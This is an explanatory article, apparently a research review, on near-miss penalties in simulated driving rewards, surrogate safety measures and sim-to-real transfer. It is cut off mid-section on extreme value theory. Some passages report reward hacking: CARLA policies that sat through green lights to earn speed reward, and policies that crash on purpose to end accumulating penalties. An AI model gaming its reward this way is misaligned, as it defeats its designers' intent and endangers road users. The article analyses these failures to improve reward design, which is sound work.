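# Near-miss penalties in simulated driving and whether they transfer to real roads

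## Near-misses, dense penalties and the gap between simulator and road

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to turn what it observes into steering, braking and acceleration. Developers can write the policy by hand, fit it to recordings of human drivers, or let software find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Because trial and error is dangerous on real streets, nearly all of this learning happens in simulators. The designer specifies a reward, a number that rises when the simulated car makes progress and falls when it does something bad, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

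Most of these rewards penalize crashes. Some also penalize near-misses, in which road users almost collide. A simulated car that passes a cyclist with 20 cm to spare gets no crash penalty, but the same pass on a real road could cause an injury because cyclists wobble and brakes take time to work. Whether a policy penalized for near-misses in simulation drives more safely on real roads is a separate and harder question.

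### One step of training

A simulator advances in short steps. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drive a car, called the ego vehicle, behind another car through traffic lights. Every 0.04 s, the policy receives an observation consisting of the ego vehicle's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the light. It outputs an action, here a single acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s². The simulator then moves the cars, computes a reward and produces the next state, from which the next observation comes.

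The algorithm does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected discounted sum

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety*, who trained a roadside computer to control several connected cars at once, set γ to 0.99. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts for about 0.37 of its face value, so a certain crash penalty of 50 at that distance weighs about 18 in the present decision.

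The algorithm can learn from that penalty only if it has crashes to learn from. An untrained policy crashes often, but as it improves, crashes become rarer and the training data contains less information about how to avoid them. Liu and Feng formalize this as a theorem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They define the rarity r of safety-critical events as minus the base-ten logarithm of their probability, so r = 6 means that one sample in a million is critical. An algorithm decides which way to adjust the policy by averaging over a batch of samples. If the ordinary samples add only noise to that average, its variance is at least 10^r times what it would be if the algorithm counted only the critical samples, which is a factor of at least a million at r = 6.

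Liu and Feng correctly describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but r is itself a logarithm, so the bound grows only in inverse proportion to the probability. The theorem also assumes that uneventful samples contribute nothing on average. That assumption fits their own example, training hostile background traffic to test an automated car, better than it fits a driving policy, which learns skills such as staying in lane from uneventful driving. For a driving policy, the theorem supports only the weaker claim that the part of the signal that concerns crashes gets noisier as crashes get rarer.

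Close calls are more common than crashes. If the two have the same causes, which researchers can test with traffic data, penalizing close calls gives the algorithm many more samples from which to learn caution.

### Measuring a close call

Traffic engineers had a similar problem, because any one junction has too few crashes to study. In the late 1960s, researchers began to count conflicts as well. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the objective measurement of such conflicts to work by Hayward, Hydén and Allen in the 1970s. A quantity computed from motion and used in place of crash counts is called a surrogate safety measure. There are dozens of these measures, and *Deep Learning Serves Traffic Safety Analysis* (2022) groups them by whether they yield a time, a distance or a deceleration.

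Time-to-collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits to Hayward in 1972, is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car behind another,

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

A 20 m gap that closes at 5 m/s gives a time to collision (TTC) of 4 s. When the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap isn't closing, so TTC is infinite.

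Required deceleration, which the literature often calls DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), is the braking that would just prevent contact if the leader held its speed:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the same case, the required deceleration is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625 m/s², which is light braking. The follower would match the leader's speed after 8 s, just as the gap reached zero. Situations with the same TTC can require different levels of braking. A gap of 80 m that closes at 20 m/s also has a TTC of 4 s but requires 2.5 m/s², more than the 2 m/s² that Kumar and colleagues take as comfortable.

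Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road where the paths cross and the other arriving there:

PET = arrival time of the second − departure time of the first

If a turning car clears the patch at 3.0 s and an oncoming car reaches it at 4.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. TTC may have been infinite throughout that encounter. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a model that treats vehicles as points moving at constant speed will almost never predict contact between two crossing vehicles, because both points would have to be in the same place at the same instant. Giving the vehicles their real size helps, as does checking several possible trajectories for each. PET also has a drawback for training. Its value is unknown until the encounter is over, so a reward that uses it at every step has to predict when the second vehicle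 will arrive.

TTC can miss danger even in car-following, the situation it suits best. If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 5 m between them, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 1 s later, they collide about 1.1 s after the leader starts braking. In the first second, the leader loses 8 m/s and the gap shrinks by ½ × 8 × 1² = 4 m, leaving 1 m. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the speed difference stays at 8 m/s and the last metre closes in an eighth of a second.

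TTC falls below 4 s roughly 0.15 s after the leader starts to brake. But with a 5 m gap at that speed, the follower has to brake within 0.2 s of the leader to avoid a collision, so the alarm leaves only about 0.05 s to respond.

Other measures detect this case because they are calculated for a worse scenario than constant speed. One is the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD). *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines it as the distance left between two vehicles if the leader brakes to a stop and the follower keeps its speed for a fixed reaction time before also braking to a stop. With the numbers above, the follower needs a gap of 25 m but has 5 m, so PICUD is 5 − 25 = −20 m.

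### What the reward charges for

An event-only penalty is a negative reward given only when a crash or other violation happens. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) subtracts 50 for a collision and adds 100 for reaching the goal; it includes a safety-distance term only in a baseline built for comparison. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) uses a separate cost for safety, which also counts only safety-critical events. Under rules like these, passing a cyclist at 10 cm brings no penalty, just like passing at 2 m.

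A dense penalty is a negative reward given at every time step, and it grows as danger grows. The plainest form is a hinge on distance:

r = −w × max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

A distance hinge penalty is zero while the distance d stays above a threshold d₀ and becomes steadily more negative below it. The road-edge term in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) also turns negative below a threshold. A distance hinge with d₀ above 5 m would penalize the tailgater in the example, but because it does not depend on speed, it would give the same penalty for a 5 m gap in a traffic jam.

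Kumar and colleagues apply the hinge to time instead. Their penalty is (TTC/4)² − 1 whenever TTC is below 4 s and zero otherwise. The threshold is a choice: they cite earlier work in which it ranges from 1.5 to 5 s. Yu and colleagues do without one and use an exponential,

r = −α × exp(−TTC/β)

summed over all pairs of vehicles within a set radius, with α = 2 and β = 3 s. The table gives the charge per step for one pair of vehicles, before any further weighting. Both designs add 50 for a crash.

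| Situation | Event-only | Squared hinge below 4 s | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC 8 s | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| TTC 4 s | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |
| TTC 2 s | 0 | −0.75 | −1.03 |
| TTC 1 s | 0 | −0.94 | −1.43 |
| Equal speeds, 5 m gap | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −50 | −50 |

With the exponential, about 35 steps at a TTC of 1 s add up to the same penalty as a crash, ignoring the discount. The sum depends on how long a step lasts, so halving the step without changing the weights doubles the penalty for the same encounter. Yu and colleagues also compute TTC oddly, dividing distance by the absolute difference in velocity, which is the same whether two cars are approaching or drawing apart.

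The row for equal speeds shows a problem with penalties based on time to collision (TTC). TTC has no finite value when both cars travel at the same speed, so a driver tailgating at 90 km/h receives no penalty until the car ahead brakes.

A predicted-collision cost can close that hole. At each step the designer's code rolls the scene forward a few seconds under several assumptions about what the others will do, and charges for the share of those futures that end in contact:

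r = −w × (futures with a collision ÷ futures simulated)

If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² in one of the futures, the tailgater is penalized at once. A penalty on negative PICUD applies the same idea to a single future. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the futures. If they come from a traffic model in which nobody brakes hard, the penalty will be zero in the tailgating case as well.

Any dense penalty can also make a car too timid. Kumar and colleagues observe that a time-to-collision (TTC) penalty alone encourages the following car to stay far back and waste road space, so they add a reward that peaks when the gap is 2 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 s. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also presents its risk-aware reward as a balance between risk and efficiency. Because a policy trained with the penalty could still choose unsafe actions, Kumar and colleagues override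 it with full braking whenever the gap falls below a computed safe distance. A low crash count from such a system reflects the combined effect of the penalty and the override.

### Whether the extra terms are needed

Reward shaping means adding reward terms beyond the success or failure of the task, and people who train driving policies disagree about it. Supporters argue that feedback at every step shows the algorithm which actions helped, long before the outcome is known. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which combines a shaped reward with a large crash penalty, reports that its policy learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero. In this setup the car collects no reward after a collision, so when it crashes it still loses all the reward it would have collected later.

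In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue against dense penalties. They reward progress along the route, and a collision ends the episode with a small extra deduction. Earlier researchers had found such simple rewards too weak a signal once other road users were present, and at first Jaeger and colleagues found the same. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, their policy reached a driving score of 21, against 34 for one trained with the elaborate shaped reward of Roach, an earlier planner. When they quadrupled the number of samples in each update, the score rose to 38 with the simple reward and fell to 2 with the shaped one.

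They also describe a loophole in Roach's reward, which rewards the car at every step for driving at the right speed. At a red light, the right speed is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through behaviour that fits the reward's wording but defeats its purpose. The terms at fault in Roach were for speed, position and orientation, so the comparison is good evidence that shaped rewards can go wrong but little evidence about a term for danger in particular.

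Near-miss terms are uncommon in CARLA research. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their table of reward terms lists 72 papers with a collision penalty and three with a reward for keeping clear of nearby obstacles. They also mention rarer terms, including a time-to-collision penalty in two papers and a penalty for entering a safety buffer around pedestrians in one. Counting every term for headway, following distance or time gap at a crossing brings the total to about ten.

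Practice differs by field, though. Kumar and colleagues describe time-to-collision criteria as widespread in car-following models and name five earlier models that use one. The CARLA papers also seldom measure behaviour they do not penalise. The metrics that Delavari and colleagues found in at least five studies include collision rate and lane deviation, but none measures how close the car came to things it did not hit.

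### Where simulator and road differ

The reality gap is the difference between simulator and road in what the policy observes, how the vehicle responds, and how other road users behave. Delavari and colleagues cite mismatches of all three kinds as the reason Roach, which does well in CARLA, is hard to transfer to real roads.

The simulator and the road differ first in what the policy observes. Jaeger and colleagues' policy receives an exact overhead map of its surroundings from the simulator. A real car has to build that map from its sensors. In heavy rain it may detect a pedestrian a second late or place her half a metre from where she is, and the policy then keeps its usual distance from the wrong spot.

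Vehicle dynamics cover everything between the command and the movement. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, the car is a point that carries out each commanded acceleration exactly. A real car on a wet road brakes later and less hard than commanded. Yu and colleagues added a fixed 50 ms delay to their simulation to approximate the transmission and decision delay they observed in their physical system. At 25 m/s, a car travels 1.25 m in that time. Delavari and colleagues note that simulations that leave out such errors overestimate the safety margin.

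The behaviour of other road users is probably the hardest part of a simulator to get right. In the car-following simulation, the lead car replays a recorded or generated speed trace regardless of what the follower does. A real driver with a car 5 m off the bumper may tap the brakes, speed up, or look in the mirror and miss the traffic light. At a junction, a policy trained with simulated drivers who always yield learns that it can turn across oncoming traffic, and it will be unprepared for a real driver who does not yield.

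A near-miss penalty does not directly close the gap between simulator and road. The penalty applies only in the simulator, but the policy trained with it may have learned to leave extra room, and would still do so on the road. An extra metre can make up for either half a metre of position error or a brake that responds slowly, though it does not help if the car never detects a pedestrian.

The claim that "near-miss penalties make driving safer" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. First, it can mean that a policy trained with the penalty drives more safely in its training simulator than an otherwise identical policy trained without it. Testing this requires comparing crashes and margins rather than rewards, because the reward already includes the penalty. Second, it can mean that the advantage remains when both policies are moved, without further training, to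 a simulator with different sensors, vehicle physics or traffic (zero-shot transfer). Third, it can mean that the advantage remains on real roads. Liu and Feng cite an estimate that evaluating the safety of even one automated vehicle by driving it there would take hundreds of millions of miles.

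## Theory: why the best simulated policy may drive too close

Simple arithmetic shows how a policy can be the best possible one in its simulator and still be dangerous on the road. Take an invented example. A car has to pass a parked van and leaves a margin of m metres. Each metre of margin costs 1, because swinging wide takes time and road space, and a collision costs 1,000. The car never ends up exactly where it was heading. Its position error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the car hits the van when the error towards the van is larger than m. The expected cost of a pass is then

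cost(m) = m + 1,000 × P(error > m)

An extra centimetre of margin is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected collision penalty by more than the 0.01 it takes off the score. At the best margin, m, the two amounts are equal, so 1,000 × φ(m/σ) ÷ σ = 1, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

With a simulated error of σ = 0.1 m, the best margin is about 0.41 m and the collision chance is about 1 in 43,000. If the real error is 0.3 m, because real sensors and steering are less exact, the policy still leaves 0.41 m and hits about one van in 11. Training worked, since it found the best margin for the simulator. If the simulator had used an error of 0.3 m, the best margin would have been 1.14 m, with a collision chance of about 1 in 13,000.

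A simulator with too much noise can cause the opposite error, producing a car that leaves more room than it needs. So the theory implies that simulated policies tend to drive too close when the simulator is more predictable than the road, not that they always do.

A natural remedy is a bigger crash penalty, but in this example it does surprisingly little. Raising the price of a collision from 1,000 to 1,000,000 moves the best margin from 0.41 m to 0.55 m, and with the real error of 0.3 m the car still hits one van in 30. At 0.55 m, fewer than one simulated pass in 50 million ends in a collision, so there is almost nothing left for the crash penalty to act on. (The bell curve makes this worse than it has to be. If the simulator produced occasional large errors, the crash penalty would do more.)

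### Adding a penalty below one metre

Now add a distance hinge with a threshold of 1 m and a weight of w per metre:

cost(m) = m + 1,000 × P(error > m) + w × max(0, 1 − m)

The table gives the best margin in the simulator, where the error is 0.1 m, and the chance of a collision per pass at that margin when the real error is larger.

| Hinge weight w | Best margin in the simulator | Real error 0.3 m | Real error 0.5 m |
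|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 m | 1 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 m | 1 in 13 | 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 1.00 m | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 44 |

At weight 0.5 the penalty barely changes the car's margin, because an extra metre reduces the penalty by 0.5 but adds 1 for the detour. At weight 5 the reduction in penalty outweighs the added detour all the way up to 1 m, where the penalty ends, so the best margin is exactly 1 m. The best margin jumps from 0.51 m at weight 0.99 to 1 m at weight 1. Increasing the weight further has no effect, and even a weight of 500 gives a margin of 1 m.

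So the penalty protects only to the extent that its threshold and weight account for the real error. If the weight is less than the reward lost per metre of extra clearance, the car drives as close as it would without the penalty. Once the weight is large enough, the protection depends on the threshold, and 1 m is plenty for an error of 0.3 m but too little for 0.5 m. Designing a real reward is harder than this example suggests, because the designer doesn't know in advance how much reward the car loses per metre of clearance. That amount depends on the traffic, the speed reward and the width of the street.

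### Why training finds the simulator's errors

A simulator that is right on average can still overestimate the policy chosen with it. Suppose two lines through a junction are equally good in reality, and the simulator scores each of them one point too high or too low at random. Neither score is biased, but the algorithm takes the line with the higher score. That score is a point too high in three cases out of four and a point too low in the fourth, so on average the chosen line looks half a point better than it is. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) treats the same effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in data-driven decisions generally.

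Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to robotics as the simulation optimization bias. They train a policy on n simulators whose physical parameters, such as mass and friction, they draw at random. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average return of policy θ over those n simulators and J(θ, ξ) is its return under parameters ξ, the bias is

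E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

The left-hand term is what the best policy appears to earn in the sample, and the right-hand term is the most any policy can earn over the full range. The difference is never negative, so the sample is too optimistic on average. The expected difference also can't grow as n increases.

That result assumes that the real world is one more draw from the same range as the simulators. The van example breaks this assumption because every simulated error is too small, so running a million more passes with σ = 0.1 m would only confirm the margin of 0.41 m. The bias is also in reward, not distance. It leads to thin margins only because a wider margin has drawbacks and the simulator misjudges its benefit.

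Average accuracy is a poor guide for a related reason. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can predict 99% of what happens correctly and still be wrong about one transition that a policy can learn to visit over and over. In driving, that transition might be a simulated driver who always brakes when another car noses out. Recorded traffic may contain few such moments, so the error hardly shows in the average, while a policy that has found it will nose out at every junction. Dann and colleagues want developers to choose the simulator M̂ by its worst error about any policy π:

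min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

Here V is the return that π earns, and M is the real world. One player looks for the policy whose simulated score is most wrong, and the other corrects the simulator for that policy. In tests on control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, but it was not tested on vehicles. The method needs real data from situations where the simulator is wrong, and in driving some of those situations are near-crashes.

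*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) defines sim-to-real optimality as the case where the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality, which doesn't strictly require an accurate simulator. Its method uses real data to adjust the simulator's dynamics and reward until the resulting policy does well in the real world.

In the van example, if the simulator keeps the wrong error of 0.1 m but the near-miss penalty has its hinge at 1.14 m and any weight above 1, the simulator produces the same margin as a correct one would. This happens because the error in the reward cancels the error in the physics. But choosing 1.14 m required knowing that the real error is 0.3 m, and a designer who knew that could have corrected the simulator instead.

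### Shaping that cannot add margin

There is a well-known way to add reward terms without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it is safe to add a term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Designers usually make Φ high in states that look promising. The method is called potential-based reward shaping.

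The proof is short. Add up the discounted shaping terms along a drive of T steps, and each potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the car arrives in a state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F₍T−1₎ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same whatever the car does. In an endless task, the final term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. For tasks with an end, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual convention is to set Φ to zero in every final state. Every policy's total reward then changes by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. Driving in circles can't increase the total either, since any shaping reward gained around a loop only offsets what was lost.

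In a near-miss penalty built this way, Φ could be minus the shortfall below 1 m, which is zero on open road and −0.6 at a margin of 0.4 m. Without discounting, the car loses 0.6 as it approaches the van and regains 0.6 as it pulls away. With γ = 0.99, it loses slightly less on the approach and gains 0.006 for every step it stays at that margin, and the discounted total is still exactly zero. The best margin in the simulator therefore remains 0.41 m.

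A crash is a final state, so by convention Φ is zero after it. Oddly, this means the crash cancels the earlier shaping penalty for getting close. If the designer instead leaves Φ at −1, which looks natural for a distance of zero, the shaping no longer cancels out and has the same effect as raising the crash penalty by 1. Neither version leaves a net penalty for a close pass that ends without a crash.

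Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that it has the same effect on the updates as using Φ as the learner's first estimate of how good each state is, so Φ acts as a hint about where to look. Learning can still be slow even when the potential is exact. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of every state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps, while with estimates at or just above zero it converged quickly.

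The theorem applies only to the best policy, and deep reinforcement learning usually stops short of that. A potential-based danger term could therefore leave a partly trained policy with wider or narrower margins, but any such change would depend on when training happened to stop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a reward change that depends only on transitions and isn't of this form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. A near-miss penalty is meant to favor a policy that is worse under the original reward. The 1 m policy has a higher cost by the simulator's original measure, 1.00 per pass against 0.43, but a much lower cost at a real error of 0.3 m, 1.4 against 88. Because a penalty meant to add margin has to change the objective, it can't be guaranteed to do no harm.

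### When the penalty makes things worse

The simplest way a near-miss penalty can do harm is by accumulating. With the earlier crash penalty of 50 and a hypothetical near-miss penalty of 0.5 for every step spent too close, following too closely for 100 steps is penalized as much as a crash. At Kumar and colleagues' step of 0.04 s, that is four seconds. If a crash ends the episode, a car with more than 100 such steps ahead of it receives a smaller total penalty by crashing immediately.

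Discounting weakens the incentive to crash. With γ = 0.99, an endless run of 0.5 penalties adds up to 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, which only equals the crash penalty, so crashing is never the better choice. At 0.6 per step, crashing becomes better once about 179 more such steps are expected. A designer can remove the incentive by setting the crash penalty above the largest possible penalty per step divided by 1 − γ, which here means more than 100 times that penalty, provided the other rewards are never negative.

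The exponential penalty in the earlier table can reach 2 per step for a single pair of vehicles. Before any further weighting, the crash penalty would then have to be above 200 rather than 50. Cars trained this way won't necessarily crash on purpose, because a car that can drop back can stop the penalty while losing much less reward, and a car with progress still to earn gives up that reward when it crashes. Crashing can be the better option only for a car that is boxed in and has little reward left to earn.

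Waiting can create the same problem even without a near-miss penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* describes a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the policy may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for lack of progress add up until they exceed the collision penalty. Müller and Kudenko give the general rule that when every step has the same negative reward, the best policy ends the episode as soon as possible, and a crash is one way to end it.

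*Balancing Progress and Safety* attributes this failure to safety rewards that count only collisions, and proposes a penalty for risk at every step. I doubt this part of the diagnosis is complete, because with that penalty a car waiting within the penalized distance of the obstacle would be penalized for risk as well as delay, increasing the incentive to end the episode. Two other features of the design address the problem more directly. Running out of time ends an episode without a penalty, and the collision penalty rises with speed, from half its full value at standstill to its full value at top speed.

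Too heavy a penalty causes the opposite problem, a car that won't move. In the van example, imagine a street so narrow that the car can leave at most 0.6 m. With a hinge weight of 5, the total penalty for passing is 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.6. If the reward for getting past is 2, the best policy is to stay stopped behind the van. With a weight of 50, the total penalty is 20.6, and the car would stop even if the reward were 20. Both weights produce the same 1 m margin on a wide road, so the higher weight adds no safety there but reduces mobility on the narrow street.

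Whether stopping is a failure depends on the real size of the error that the simulator modeled incorrectly. If the real error is 0.1 m, a gap of 0.6 m is safe and the car has stopped unnecessarily. If the real error is 0.3 m, the car would hit something about once in every 44 attempts to pass, so stopping is reasonable.

### Checking a reward before training with it

Some of these faults can be found by examining the reward function on paper. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four identifies a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning. The right-hand column below applies the checks to near-miss penalties, using examples that are not from the paper.

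| Check | How a near-miss penalty could fail it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The penalty prescribes a way of driving, and nobody has argued that its best policy is a good one |
| Wrong order of preference | Crashing early scores higher than a long drive in dense traffic |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking even at a very high crash rate |
| Learnable loopholes | The car tailgates at matched speed, where time-to-collision is infinite |
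| Missing attributes | The penalty covers cars and leaves out cyclists |
| Redundant attributes | A distance term and a time term both penalize the same pass |
| Design by trial and error | The designer tunes the weight until one policy looks right in one simulator |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the length of a step, so nobody can tell what the weight amounts to |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications and studied ten of them closely. For the second check, they compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and the trip with the crash scored higher in seven of them.

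The third check asks how often a car may crash before parking becomes the better choice. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and let every other trip end in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. In kilometres, the corresponding crash rate is

km per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

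The 0.5 is there because the crashed trip still covered half the distance. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. By the paper's rough estimate, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of them.

The same calculation works for a later reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1.0 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. If a parked car scores 0 and a crash ends the trip, driving and parking have the same expected reward when the chance of reaching the goal is p = 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.43. Driving therefore scores higher on average even if 57% of trips end in a crash. In that paper, though, the episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once, is penalized once and still reaches its goal finishes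 with 0.25, which is more than it would get for staying parked.

I would read this result with some care, because the check compares driving with not driving. An algorithm that can find a policy with no crashes will still select it, because 1.0 is more than 0.25. The low penalty for crashing matters when safety and progress conflict, which may be rare in a simulator with predictable traffic but happens all the time on a road.

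Raising the crash penalty to a realistic level isn't simple either. For 10 km trips and a standard of one crash per million kilometres, the penalty has to be about 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that such a large penalty would teach an unskilled policy never to move. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

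Knox and colleagues' advice on shaping is harder to reconcile with near-miss penalties. They count a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, and they follow the textbook rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One defence of the penalty is that a close pass is itself an outcome, because it frightens people and Knox and colleagues want the reward to reflect what passengers experience, but fear alone would justify only a modest penalty. I think a better defence is that their rule suits training in the world where the car will drive. In a simulator that understates the danger, a reward that measures outcomes correctly still leads to a gap of 0.41 m.

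*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no framework other than the paper's for validating driving rewards, but objects that people have to carry out the checks by hand. Working out whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour is impractical in traffic with many participants. The review calls for automatic validation and suggests starting from software that searches for critical scenarios. Such a search would find loopholes within the simulator, but it wouldn't show that the position error should have been 0.3 m.

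### Training for more than one world

The other option is to leave the reward alone and stop relying on a single simulator. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties during training and maximises the average return over the whole range. Muratore and colleagues contrast this with robust control, which looks at the worst case within known bounds:

average: maximise E[J(θ, ξ)] over the range of ξ

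worst case: maximise the smallest J(θ, ξ) in the range

Both widen the margin in the van example without a near-miss penalty. Suppose the simulator draws its position error from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m with equal probability, and the policy can't tell which one it has. A margin of 1.67 m does best on average, and 1.83 m does best in the worst case. At 1.83 m, the car hits about one van in 7,800 even when the error is 0.5 m.

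The average depends heavily on how often bad conditions occur. If the error is 0.5 m in only one run in 100 and 0.1 m in the rest, the margin with the best average result drops to 1.02 m, and a car that has the larger error on the road hits one van in 48. The worst-case margin stays at 1.83 m because it doesn't depend on how often each error occurs. The designer still has to guess either how common large errors are, when randomising, or the upper limit of the error range, when optimising for the worst case.

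Planning for the worst case can make the car too cautious. If the real error is 0.1 m, the worst-case car leaves 1.83 m where 0.41 m would have been enough, and it loses more than four times as much reward per pass. In the narrow street with 0.6 m to spare, the worst-case assumption implies hitting the van on about one attempt in nine, so the car doesn't go. Other road users make this problem worse. If the range of possible drivers includes one who never yields or slows down, a worst-case policy may wait at a busy junction until the road is empty.

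Some designers instead base the penalty on the worst case. *Balancing Progress and Safety* takes its clearances partly from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the minimum distance between road users under worst-case assumptions. The penalty is largest at contact and falls to almost zero at the desired clearance, which depends on the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles. This clearance is a better threshold than a fixed metre because it grows with the car's speed, but calculating it still requires an assumption about how hard other road users might brake.

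Dann and colleagues list further variants, in which a developer trains several models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, or penalizes the policy for straying from situations that the data cover. They object that classical worst-case methods need the set of possible dynamics in advance, which a developer who learns a simulator from data doesn't have. Constrained reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward while holding a separate safety cost below a limit, removes the need to guess a weight, but someone still has to set the limit.

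In robotics the looser approach has the better reputation. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) credits deliberately varied and mismatched simulators with dramatic progress in moving policies to the real world, though experiments would have to show how much driving policies benefit. The van example suggests why the approach can work, since the simulated range only has to include conditions as bad as the real ones. It also shows that the range can be too narrow. If the real error is 0.8 m, the car trained for a worst case of 0.5 m hits about one van in 90.

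## Traffic data on whether near-misses predict crashes

In the van example, the car's position error caused both the close passes and the collisions, so a penalty on close passes also prevented collisions. A near-miss penalty can reduce real crashes only to the extent that near-misses and crashes also share causes on real roads. Traffic engineers have studied this link since the 1960s, almost entirely in human drivers.

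### From counting conflicts to estimating crashes

*Leveraging Connected Vehicle Data for Near-Crash Detection and Analysis in Urban Environments* (2024) cites 1968 work by Perkins for the observation that near-crashes are far more common than crashes. An early method, the traffic conflict technique, estimated crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. If one conflict in 100,000 ended in a crash, a junction with 200 conflicts a day would have a crash about every 500 days. But the method required the ratio to be the same everywhere, and the count depended on the observers' judgement.

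Extreme value theory does not use the fixed ratio. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that, on roads, the method estimates crash risk from how much the closeness of encounters varies, without crash records. It assumes that closeness varies smoothly enough to extrapolate from close calls to crashes. If crashes are a different kind of event, the estimate will be wrong even if the data on close calls are good.

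Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied a version called block maxima to right-angle encounters at signalised intersections in Indiana. They filmed each intersection for 8 hours and measured post-encroachment time (PET) by hand, frame by frame, because automatic detection was too inaccurate. They then reversed the sign, so that a PET of 1.2 s became −1.2, a larger value meant more danger, and contact was at zero. Next they cut the 8 hours into 32 blocks of 15 minutes and fitted a curve to the worst values in each block. The chance that a block contains a crash is the part of the curve at or above zero:

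R = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the block's typical worst value, σ sets the spread, and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Busier blocks have worse close calls, so at most sites μ rises with n, the number of PETs under 4.5 s. At one intersection, the fitted values were μ = −4.759 + 0.308n, σ = 0.520 and ξ = −0.049. With these values, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 9,400 for a block with n = 3 and about 1 in 700 for a block with n = 6.

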